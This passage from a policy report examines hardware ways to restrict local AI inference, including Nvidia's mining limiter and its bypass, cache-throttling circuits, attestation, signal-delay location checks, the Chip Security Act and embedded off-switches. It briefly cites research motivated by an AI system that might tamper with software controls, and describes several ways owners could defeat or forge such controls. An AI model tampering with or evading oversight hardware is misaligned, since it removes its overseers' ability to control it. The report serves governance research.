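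All the puzzles work only if the owner stays connected and answers. A data-centre company could face a penalty for a missed answer, but a home computer may miss one because it is switched off. Identifying the chip that answers is also a problem. The study describes a way to recognise the type of chip from tiny rounding differences in its arithmetic, but this can't distinguish two chips of the same type. Someone with two identical cards could use one for the puzzles and the other for a language model.

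### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold gaming cards that recognised one kind of program and slowed it down. In early 2021, people were buying so many graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, that gamers struggled to find them. Miners competed to solve hash puzzles with their computers and earned new coins when they won.

The RTX 3060, launched on 25 February 2021, was the first card with the limiter. According to NVIDIA, the card's driver detected specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about 50 per cent. The company also introduced a separate line of mining cards without display outputs. NVIDIA said it wanted to leave the gaming cards for gamers, but it also had a commercial reason to keep miners from later flooding the market with used cards.

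Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (Smith, 2021) explains that it consists almost entirely of reading random locations in memory, at a speed limited by memory bandwidth. Games and even other computing work look different. AnandTech, which published the article, had not seen any other program trigger the limiter on the RTX 3060. Miners also could not change the algorithm, because the Ethereum network would have rejected their answers.

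The first version of the limiter lasted less than a month. In March Nvidia released a developer driver without the complete limiter, and RTX 3060 owners could use it to mine at full speed. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes the company's admission that it had included internal development code by mistake.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) reports that Nvidia then revised the limiter, and that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would not accept the faulty driver. Later that month the company added the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled their boxes "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limiter did not apply to "cards already purchased". Smith reports that Nvidia left out the RTX 3090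 because its high price made it less attractive to miners.

NiceHash, which makes mining software, had recovered about 70 per cent of normal mining speed by August 2021, three months after the revised cards appeared. On 7 May 2022 it announced full speed on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* gives both figures, and The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) gives the date. Several outlets tested the software and confirmed that it worked, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. Soon afterwards the two remaining models were back to about 90 per cent of normal speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080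 12GB* (2022).

The revised limiter therefore lost much of its effect in three months and nearly all of it in a year. Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and Shaver suggests in *NVIDIA removes its Lite Hash Rate crypto limiter from RTX 30-series GPUs* that this made the limiter unnecessary. In October, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had removed the limiter from a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 to over 103 million hashes a second on a related currency, but mining was no longer profitable at either speed.

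The limiter did make some cards less profitable for mining for several months. A delay of that length may be useful during a temporary shortage, but it would be much less useful against local inference, which has no comparable end date. Inference is also harder to target than mining, which used one fixed algorithm. People run many different models at different levels of quantisation, and a language model can tolerate small changes in its arithmetic that would make a mined coin invalid.

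Halving a chip's speed would also matter less to someone running a language model than it did to a miner, who lost half the income from the card. The 70-billion-weight Llama model that Javat and Kazakov ran on an RTX 5090 would still produce about 23 tokens a second at half speed, roughly four times as fast as a person reads. Software that restored full speed might still appear quickly, because many people who run local models write and share their own programs.

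### Slowing inference through the chip's memory system

A limit on AI work could slow it by much more than 50 per cent. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose adding circuits to graphics chips that can slow language models in steps while affecting other programs less. Their main concern is an AI system that has broad access to the computer it runs on and might tamper with software controls. The same circuits could in principle work against a human owner.

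They tested the idea on a simulated A100. The simulation ran typical calculations from three open-weight models while the researchers reduced one resource at a time to an eighth of normal. Most of the resources concern the L2 cache, a store on the chip that keeps copies of recently used data so that the cores don't have to fetch it from main memory. Shared memory is a smaller store inside each core. The four methods they chose had these effects:

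| Change | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache at one eighth of its capacity | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache eight times slower to respond | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache sending data at one eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory with one eighth of its access ports | 63% | 17% |

A small cache slows prefill because the chip has to repeatedly fetch the data it reuses from main memory. A slow cache has little effect on prefill, because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait. Decode reuses little data, so a small cache barely slows it, but a slow cache leaves its cores idle.

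A control would need at least two of these methods to slow both phases. The effects of most pairs of cuts overlapped, so together they slowed the chip less than expected from their separate effects. A few pairs, such as a smaller cache and slower main memory during prefill, reinforced each other.

The methods add little circuitry to a chip with 54 billion transistors. Three of them need about 5,000 to 11,000 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and limiting the shared memory ports needs none. The setting changes within one clock cycle, but the slowest method, shrinking the cache, takes about 80,000 cycles to have its full effect because data already in the cache stays until new data replaces it. The paper gives this time as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1.41 GHz it is about 57 microseconds.

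It is less clear how the results apply to a home user. Ma and Forzani simulated decode for 128 requests at once, as a commercial service might run it. A person using a model alone has one request at a time, and decode then depends even more on the bandwidth of main memory. In the simulation, cutting that bandwidth to an eighth reduced decode speed by only 51 per cent. The loss would probably be larger for a single user, and the effect of a slower cache could be larger or smaller than 80 per cent.

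An 80 per cent loss of speed would still leave a usable chatbot on a fast card. The Llama model on the RTX 5090 would drop from 46.5 to 9.3 tokens a second, which is still faster than reading speed. The slowdown would affect agents more. A 60,000-token prompt that takes almost five minutes to process on an M3 Ultra would take over 20 minutes if prefill slowed by the same proportion.

Ma and Forzani also ran six other programs from Nvidia's sample collection, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. Most slowed far less than the language-model calculations. The exception was a physics simulation that depends on shared memory, which slowed noticeably when few shared memory ports were available. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

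None of the six samples was a commercial game, an AI upscaler or a photo editor. Games may be more sensitive to the cache than these samples. Nvidia gave the RTX 4090 72 MB of L2 cache, compared with 6 MB on the RTX 3090, and said ray tracing would be among the workloads to benefit most. A deep cut in cache capacity could undo some of that gain. An AI upscaler would probably slow down too, because it uses the chip in much the same way as a language model's prefill.

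The proposed circuits require new silicon, so they could not restrict a card that someone already owns. Lowering clock speeds is a cruder method that might. The researchers found that running main memory at an eighth of its normal clock speed reduced prefill speed by 60 per cent and decode speed by 68 per cent. Existing chips already vary their clock speeds to save power, so new firmware could probably cap them at a lower speed. Ma and Forzani did not pursue this method because it affects other programs too; on a gaming card, it would slow the whole card.

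They also leave open what would trigger the slowdown. One possibility is a detector on the chip, which they say depends on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The other is a signed message from a trusted authority, but an adversary could block the message, and a computer without a network connection would never receive it. The card could instead run slowly until the authority allowed it to run fast, but that would be a licence again, and every gamer would need one.

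### Whether a chip can tell good AI from bad

Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, objects that no hardware mechanism can tell good AI from bad. Even perfect detection of inference would not answer this objection, because a chip performs almost the same operations per token when a model helps a programmer repair a security flaw as when it helps a criminal exploit one. The difference is in the text and in what people do with it. To look for that difference, the chip would have to examine its owner's prompts and answers, and it would need another model to judge them.

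Ma and Forzani reply that a chip can be slowed without first deciding whether its activity is forbidden. The slowdown can be mild when suspicion is weak and severe when it is strong, whereas a licence check or an off-switch must treat an activity as either permitted or forbidden. A slowed user must either wait longer for answers of the same quality or switch to a smaller, usually weaker model, and the delay gives people time to investigate.

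A graded response works best where somebody can investigate. If an agent in a data centre started behaving strangely, the operator could cut its speed by 80 per cent and look at its recent actions. A false alarm would slow the agent for an hour. A home computer usually has no operator to investigate, so the time gained by slowing it would go unused. Someone still has to decide which chips to slow and by how much, but mistakes do less harm. In the example with 5 per cent errors, 4.75 million people would have a slower game instead of a disabled card, though many of them would still complain.

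Heim's objection is weaker if the aim is to limit the total amount of AI work, since such a limit covers useful and harmful work alike. The control would still have to distinguish AI from games or slow both. If the larger gaming cards do about 0.5 per cent of the world's inference, as estimated earlier, slowing them by 80 per cent would cut the total by only 0.4 per cent. Cutting inference in data centres by 1 per cent would reduce the total by more than twice as much, without slowing games.

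## Remote attestation and location checks

In some controls, a person or organisation outside the machine, called the relying party, asks a chip for evidence about itself and then grants or withholds something. Remote attestation gives evidence of what the chip is and what firmware or software it runs. A location check shows roughly where the chip is. Neither interferes with the chip's work, which helps explain why Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported data-centre chips but has not pursued licences.

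### One attestation, step by step

When Nvidia makes an H100, it places a private key in the chip that no other chip has. It also issues a certificate, a signed file confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an H100 in a data centre has new firmware with a licence check:

1. The regulator's server picks a long random number and sends it to the data centre.
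2. The chip collects its measurements, which are short fingerprints of the firmware and settings it started with.
3. The chip puts the random number and the measurements into a report and signs the report with its private key.
4. The server uses the certificate to confirm that Nvidia made the chip, and the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the report.
5. The server checks that the report contains the number it just sent, so the data centre can't reuse an old report.
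6. The server compares the measurements with the values that Nvidia publishes for each approved version.
7. The regulator decides what to do, for example whether to renew the chip's licence.

The graphics chip's report covers only the chip's firmware and settings. To learn which programs are running, the regulator also needs a report from the server's main processor, which can measure the operating system and other software as they load. If the approved software checks the fingerprint of a model file before opening it, the two reports together show which model the machine has loaded. This method is far more precise than guessing the model from power use or memory traffic, but it requires the owner's cooperation.

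### Why attestation blocks nothing by itself

In this example, the licence check could stop the chip, while the report only proves that the check is there. If the data centre ignored the regulator's request, the chip would keep running at full speed until its licence ran out, and a chip with the old firmware would keep running indefinitely.

Someone running a downloaded model at home needs nothing from a relying party, so no outside party has an opportunity to refuse to let the model run. The weights are on the computer's disk, and the program that runs them is usually open-source. Its developers could make it request an attestation before loading a model, but the computer's owner could remove that step or keep an older version.

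Attestation can't show that an owner has no other machines. A company could truthfully attest a thousand chips and run forbidden work on fifty more it never declared. To rule this out, a regulator would need an independent count of the company's chips, from sales records or inspections.

### Where a relying party could refuse

A model developer could publish its weights only in encrypted form and release the decryption key only to approved chips. The user's machine would first create a temporary key pair in protected memory and include the public key in its attestation report. If the developer's server accepted the report, it would use that public key to encrypt the decryption key before sending it. Only that machine could then recover the decryption key and unlock the weights, which it would keep in memory that the owner could not read.

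Such a release would give the developer much more control than an ordinary download. The approved software could include a filter that refused certain requests, and an owner who removed the filter would change the measurements and receive no key. The developer could also require a new key every month and stop supplying keys if the model proved dangerous, so users would need the developer's continuing permission to run the model on their own machines.

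Apple has offered something similar since 2020. Developers can encrypt a model inside an app, and the device fetches the key from Apple when it first loads the model. An encrypted release would be less secure on a gaming computer, because GeForce cards don't support remote attestation. Users would also lose some advantages of open-weight models, such as being able to retrain them, quantise them or inspect how they work.

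Encrypting a model's weights for particular chips protects them only until someone obtains an unencrypted copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone posted them publicly online. Meta had not encrypted the weights for particular chips, so they were easy to copy. Encryption would make the first unencrypted copy harder to obtain, but anyone who had it could duplicate it just as easily.

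An online service can also act as a relying party. Many banking apps already won't run on phones that fail an attestation, and a game company could require proof that a player's graphics card had a government-approved restriction on AI. People who wanted to play would have a reason to install the restriction, though they could still run language models on a second computer. Attestation for everyday services also meets resistance. In 2023 Google proposed letting websites request a signed statement about a visitor's device, but dropped the plan within months after Mozilla and others objected that sites could use it to block unfamiliar browsers and operating systems.

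A cloud host is in a stronger position because it owns the machines and can close a customer's account. Attestation lets it prove to a regulator or customer that it has set up the machines as promised. Apple already uses attestation at scale. iPhones send requests to its AI servers only after verifying that the servers run software Apple has published for inspection.

Governments are starting to put more duties on cloud hosts. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that new American rules on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November. Eastland describes them as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters that could train advanced models. The rules cover who rents the chips and mainly target training, but a government could also restrict customers' inference through their cloud hosts.

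None of these relying parties can withdraw weights that are already public. Downloading the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 takes about ten hours on a home connection of 100 megabits a second. If Z.AI switched to releasing only encrypted versions, the existing copies would keep working. A cloud host could refuse to run them, and a game company could refuse to serve computers that held them, but people who had copies could still run them offline. Encrypted release can therefore restrict future models if their developers choose it, and it matters more as those models get further ahead of the ones already published.

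### When the owner has the machine

In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestations from Intel and AMD processors. Intel and AMD replied that these features are not meant to resist physical attacks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that keys stored in graphics chips face a similar risk.

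That reply is reasonable for these products' original purpose, which was to protect a cloud customer's data from other customers and from the host's software and remote staff. It is much less reassuring for encrypted weights on a home computer, where the protection has to withstand the owner, who can work on the machine for as long as they like.

A data centre is easier to protect because a regulator can add locks, cameras, seals and surprise inspections. The regulator can also limit the damage from a stolen key by refusing to accept that key again.

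Tee and Happel propose replacing the stored key with a hardware fingerprint, a pattern of tiny physical differences that distinguishes one chip from another of the same model. They re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. A regulator would have to distinguish among millions of chips despite years of ageing and changes in temperature, so these results are preliminary. A fingerprint also doesn't show which firmware the chip runs.

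### How signal delay locates a chip

A location check adds a clock to attestation. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km a millisecond. If the chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The limit is 1,500 km if part of the route might use radio, which travels at nearly the full speed of light. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the network equipment and the chip add delays.

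If a chip exported to a data centre in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 km from that server by fibre. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Using several landmark servers narrows the area further, because the chip must be within the maximum distance implied by each server's response time.

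The check can prove that a chip is close to a server but not that it is far away, because a slow reply may come from a busy network or an indirect route. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which summarises an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, adds that a chip that is switched off, in storage or offline sends no location at all. A regulator therefore has to treat repeated slow or missing replies as a reason to investigate. That makes sense for a data centre whose operator has promised to keep its chips online, but a home computer may be offline because its owner has switched it off.

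According to an analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, cited by El Español, the method could hardly locate a chip to within less than 20 km even in the best conditions. CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). An error of 20 km corresponds to only 0.2 milliseconds of round-trip time, so small network delays matter. Either accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on.

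The equipment is cheap compared with the chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that worldwide checks would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s using servers rented from Google, so existing cloud servers might be enough.

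In an interview in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise says that he and other CSET researchers compared signal delay with other ways to locate a chip: satellite positioning, inspections in person, by post or by video, and inventory software. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only signal delay and physical inspections qualified. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. This result depends on their assumptions about costs and smuggling, which nobody can measure well. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious reply.

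A location check can show that someone may have moved a chip to a country where it isn't allowed, but not what the chip is running. An accelerator in Singapore returns the same result whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. El Español notes that the check also can't show whether the authorised company or another customer in the same building is using the chip. Location is useful evidence for enforcing export rules because they depend heavily on the country. A rule on inference would depend on what people do with a model, and they can misuse it without moving the chip.

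### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's location service began as an optional update. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported in December 2025 that the company had shown it privately but had not released it. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the service would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to start with Blackwell chips and was exploring support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations.

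The service became part of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid, customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. It can read data from the chips but can't change how they work, so it can't slow or stop a model. The service supports Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but uses attestation only on the last two. An H100 can sign a report, but the service doesn't appear to use this, so its readings from H100s are easier to falsify.

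Fleet Intelligence is still optional for most customers, but Nvidia's new rule requires it for neoclouds outside the United States. This rule is a supplier's condition, not a law. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or explained how it will verify locations during government audits. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar. It has announced no such requirement for gaming cards.

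### What the Chip Security Act requires

Congress has been considering a legal requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and a bipartisan group of eight members introduced a House version. The original text gave companies 180 days to comply. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill that extended this to a year.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) set out a detailed text in June. Congressional leaders had not released the final wording by early December, so it may differ.

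The June text covers products in export categories 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, as well as functionally equivalent products. Category 5A002.z contains encryption products that are also as powerful as restricted AI chips. The text excludes anything not designed or marketed for data centres, ordinary central processors, and chips that mainly direct network traffic. Nvidia's fastest gaming cards are powerful enough to fall under American export controls, but the Act would not apply to them. It also would not apply to any chip inside the United States.

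Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers to another party within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or another that the department names. It can take several forms:

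- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips;
- location checks by signal delay, using secure software or firmware;
- another method, or a combination, that the department finds convincing.

A company could therefore comply without any tracking in the chip, if the department allowed it. The text also says it does not direct the department to require a location mechanism that needs physical hardware changes.

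Under the same part of the text, the Act may not be read as directing the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as a kill switch or geofencing (a restriction on where a chip works). This clause limits how officials may interpret the Act. It doesn't forbid chip makers to install kill switches, although CAIS Action Fund describes it as a prohibition on them. Another clause leaves the department's powers under other laws unchanged.

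If the Act became law in mid-December 2026, the June text would produce this timetable:

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement for covered chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if the department wants one after that review | 2 years after the review | December 2030 |

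The reviews must consider ways to prevent tampering and may consider ways to prevent unauthorised use. This is the closest the Act comes to controlling what happens on a chip, and the clause on kill switches would still apply. The department could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and if certain other conditions were met.

The main requirement applies when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it largely excludes chips already abroad. A data centre that bought its accelerators in 2025 and keeps them would not have to add anything. But the department could verify the location of chips exported earlier and record where each one is and who uses it.

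### From committee to the defence bill

The Act's supporters have tried more than once to attach it to a larger bill so that it would not need a separate vote in each chamber. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a rewritten version dated 15 July, appears on a site for proposed amendments, which suggests that the sponsors were already looking for a larger bill to attach it to. Huizenga's amendment of June 2026 was apparently meant for the House's version of the annual defence bill.

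By November the Senate's version included the Act. The Korea Times quotes Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, as promising to get chip provisions from the Senate's version into the final bill. His wording implies that the House's version lacked at least some of them.

Eastland reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December 2026. The Act changed little in negotiations between the two chambers, but it will become law only if Congress passes the defence bill and the president signs it. Eastland notes that the defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act's chances are good.

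### The arguments over tracking

Supporters point to the scale of smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each equalled an H100, that would be about 3 per cent of the world total that Epoch AI estimated in January 2026. The smuggling estimate is uncertain because researchers can observe only detected smuggling. According to Infobae, Nvidia has called the known diversion "insignificant" compared with China's existing computing capacity.

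CAIS Action Fund also argues that tracking could allow more exports, because officials could approve more sales to buyers who could prove where their chips were. Without tracking, the United States has to choose between blocking sales to countries where smugglers operate and accepting that some chips will reach China. The group says that signal-delay software would not have access to a customer's models, data or calculations, and that chip companies would contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

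The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the Act because a voluntary service leaves out anyone who chooses not to use it. This argument is strong because smugglers have no reason to install tracking software. Nvidia's rule for neoclouds only partly solves this problem, since a smuggler may buy through another kind of company.

Opponents doubt that tracking would work at the necessary scale. In 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked for a full technical review before any legislation, and pointed out that many data centres keep their computers off the internet. CAIS Action Fund replies that such sites could use inspections instead, and that an industry can't reasonably oppose deployment and also cite the lack of it as evidence against tracking. Nvidia's decision to require its own software also weakens the claim that tracking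 is unworkable, but it doesn't show that the software can catch smugglers, because nearly all the chips covered so far belong to customers who chose to install it.

A second objection is that location means little without context. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but a weaker one against using location to decide which sites to inspect, as CSET recommends.

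Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that report to an American company. Transformer notes that this could help Huawei and other competitors, though their chips still lagged in quality and quantity when the article appeared. Buyers may accept a location check more readily than a licence, because a chip that fails the check keeps working. But the Chinese government has already questioned Nvidia about tracking, and it may still object to location checks.

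Others think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. She also considers the deadlines far too long given how fast AI is advancing. The June text further weakens the Act by requiring verification only as far as the department's own report recommends, rather than "to the maximum extent practicable", as in the committee's version.

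For restricting local inference, the most useful part of the Act might be its record of who holds each exported chip. A government that later wanted attestations or usage licences from foreign data centres would know whom to ask. The record would not cover gaming cards, Macs or data-centre chips inside the United States, because the Act leaves them out.

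## Controls built into new chips

Owners can't opt out of a restriction built into a new chip's circuits, as they could by refusing a firmware update or ignoring a request for attestation. The two most detailed designs of this kind, the off-switch in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and a scheme called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, were designed for data-centre accelerators.

### Licence checks throughout the chip

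With a firmware licence, one check protects the whole chip. The embedded off-switch has thousands of checks, each in a small circuit known as a security block. Every block does some minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has an allowance left. The chip gets permission to work in six steps:

1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero, so the chip can't compute.
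2. Each block generates a long random number.
3. A controller on the chip collects the numbers, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of governments.
4. The authoriser signs a licence for each number and sends the licences back.
5. Each block checks its licence against a public key in its own circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance.
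6. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block allows. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

An owner could reuse an old licence if a random number repeated, but each number has 128 bits, so the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about 10⁻²⁵. The authoriser can't rely on a signal to stop a chip, since the owner could keep the chip offline behind shielding. It has to stop issuing licences and wait for the allowances to run out.

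Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. In a chip the size of an H100, with 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up this share:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leave little room for circuits that detect tampering and hide secrets from someone measuring the chip's power use. Hiding secrets matters less in the main design, because its blocks hold only a public key, which doesn't need to be secret. Even at double the size, the blocks would together take up only 1 per cent of the chip.

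This design should be much harder to defeat than firmware. A well-timed disturbance in the power supply can make a single signature check pass when it should fail, but with this design an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. A focused ion beam, the usual tool for editing a chip's wiring, is too coarse for the features on the newest chips. The design is meant to stop someone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, but unlocking even one would take thousands of edits.

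A flaw in the blocks' logic would be more serious, because anyone who found it could unlock every chip with the same design. *Embedded Off-Switches* therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that use different cryptography or none.

Like a firmware licence, the blocks would stop games as well as language models, so Ma and Forzani consider a full shutdown too drastic. A later version might license only particular models, but nobody has worked out how. A home computer would also need new licences each time its owner switched it on.

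### A second processor to check the first

Hardware can restrict some models without affecting other work only if it examines what the chip is doing. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. This processor can read the data and instructions that go in and out and apply rules to them. A sealed enclosure holds both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys inside and may also blow fuses to disable the chip permanently.

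Signed updates can change the rules. Depending on the set-up, the signature might have to come from the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states. The guarantee processor could also require a new update every three months and block the chip whenever one was overdue. This would work as another kind of licence, because whoever signs the updates could stop the chip by withholding one.

The series describes several rules that would affect inference:

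- The chip runs only approved models, with their protections against misuse switched on.
- A model can move only to other approved chips, so nobody can copy it to an ordinary one.
- Work above a certain size needs a licence.
- The chip refuses some kinds of dangerous data, such as certain biological data.
- The operator has to spend a minimum amount of computation on supervising the model.

A list of approved models would restrict local inference most. The guarantee processor could take a fingerprint of the weights as they loaded and check it against the list. But every quantised or retrained copy has a different fingerprint, so someone would have to approve each one. An owner could also disguise a model's weights as another kind of data, such as the images in a game. To prevent that, the list would have to cover every program as well as every model, as on a games console. That might suit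 a data centre that serves only a few models, but people buy graphics cards partly because the cards can run any program.

The guarantee processor could also help limit the total amount of inference. It can sign a record of each job, and guarantee processors on different chips can combine their records into a single statement. If the declared jobs added up to a data centre's full capacity, the operator would have shown that it had no capacity left for undeclared work. A regulator would not have to see the models or the customers' requests.

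Nobody has published a measurement of how much the guarantee processor would slow a chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives only a rough guess at the acceptable extra cost: 1 to 2 per cent in normal circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with high-level support. The loss of speed could be larger or smaller than these increases in cost.

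For one person using one chip, the slowdown during decode would probably be slight. The chip rereads the weights for every token, but its memory is inside the enclosure, so these reads don't pass through the guarantee processor. The weights pass through it once, when the model loads. If the processor could fingerprint 2 GB a second, a 16 GB model would take eight seconds longer to start. The delay would matter more for a model split across several chips, because they may exchange partial results at every layer. It might also affect games, which send new data to the card for every frame.

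### A signed budget for inference

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) proposes using a guarantee processor to meter inference. Each licence specifies a model, a budget, a period and any further conditions. The budget is set in units the hardware can count, such as operations, tokens, running time or calls to outside tools. The chip deducts each use without a network connection and stops when the budget or the period runs out. A fixed safety ceiling limits every budget, however many people want a larger one.

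A budget of 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations would be enough for a million tokens from a dense model with 32 billion weights, or almost 11 million from a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active weights. If the licence didn't name the model, an owner could get more tokens from the same budget by switching to the second one.

The proposal is for AI agents that affect a whole community, such as one that manages a town's electricity supply. People who want the agent to run pay into one fund, and people who want it stopped pay into another. The system then works out the support on each side from the individual payments c₁, c₂ and so on:

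support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Five supporters who pay 4 each have a combined support of (5 × 2)² = 100. A single objector who pays 36 counts for 36, so the agent can run even though the objector paid more than the supporters together. The agent's budget grows with the margin, up to the ceiling.

This is a mathematical model, and nobody has built the device it needs. Chandra and colleagues write that hardware mechanisms "now prototype" this kind of enforcement, but the guarantee processor they rely on is only a design. They also list consumer chatbots and personal assistants among the poor fits for their scheme, since a personal assistant has one user and no community to vote on it. A regulator could keep the meter without the vote, but would then have to decide how many tokens each person may have.

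### How close the designs are to working

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or functional prototypes exist | Export controls, physical inspections, cloud hosts refusing customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, attestation with existing commercial features |
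| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering on the chip, guarantee processors, embedded off-switches, remote slowing or disabling |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' signatures, limits on connections built into chips |

Ansari based the ratings on published documents and took the more cautious view where the documents disagreed. Remote disabling has a second rating, "speculative", for its political prospects. All the examples that could stop or meter a model on a chip its owner controls are in the lower half of the table.

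Nobody appears to have published a working prototype of an embedded off-switch or a complete guarantee processor since then. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip, which is far simpler than a processor that reads the chip's data. In 2025 they set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic.

Ansari also argues that governance hardware would be adequate even if it could be broken, as long as tampering cost more than compliance and, if the attacker is a state, left evidence that inspectors could find later. The model is nuclear inspection, where seals and records help to reveal cheating. This standard is sensible for data centres, but evidence of tampering is of little use in a home that no inspector visits.

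### Whether consumer chips would be included

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, partly because most of their controls on misuse suit these cards poorly. They don't go through the controls one by one, so the examples here are this report's own. A chip that works only near a trusted server would be awkward in a laptop, which may be carried out of the server's range. A list of approved programs would restrict what owners can run on their computers, as a games console does. A ban on large training runs would not stop someone from running a finished model on one card.

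The hardware is also a poor fit for gaming cards. An enclosure that destroys the chip when someone opens it would make it risky to replace a worn-out fan or cooling paste. For servers, Petrie and Aarne suggest building the guarantee processor into a replacement network card, which would be quicker than redesigning the accelerator. This wouldn't work for a gaming card because it has no network card to replace.

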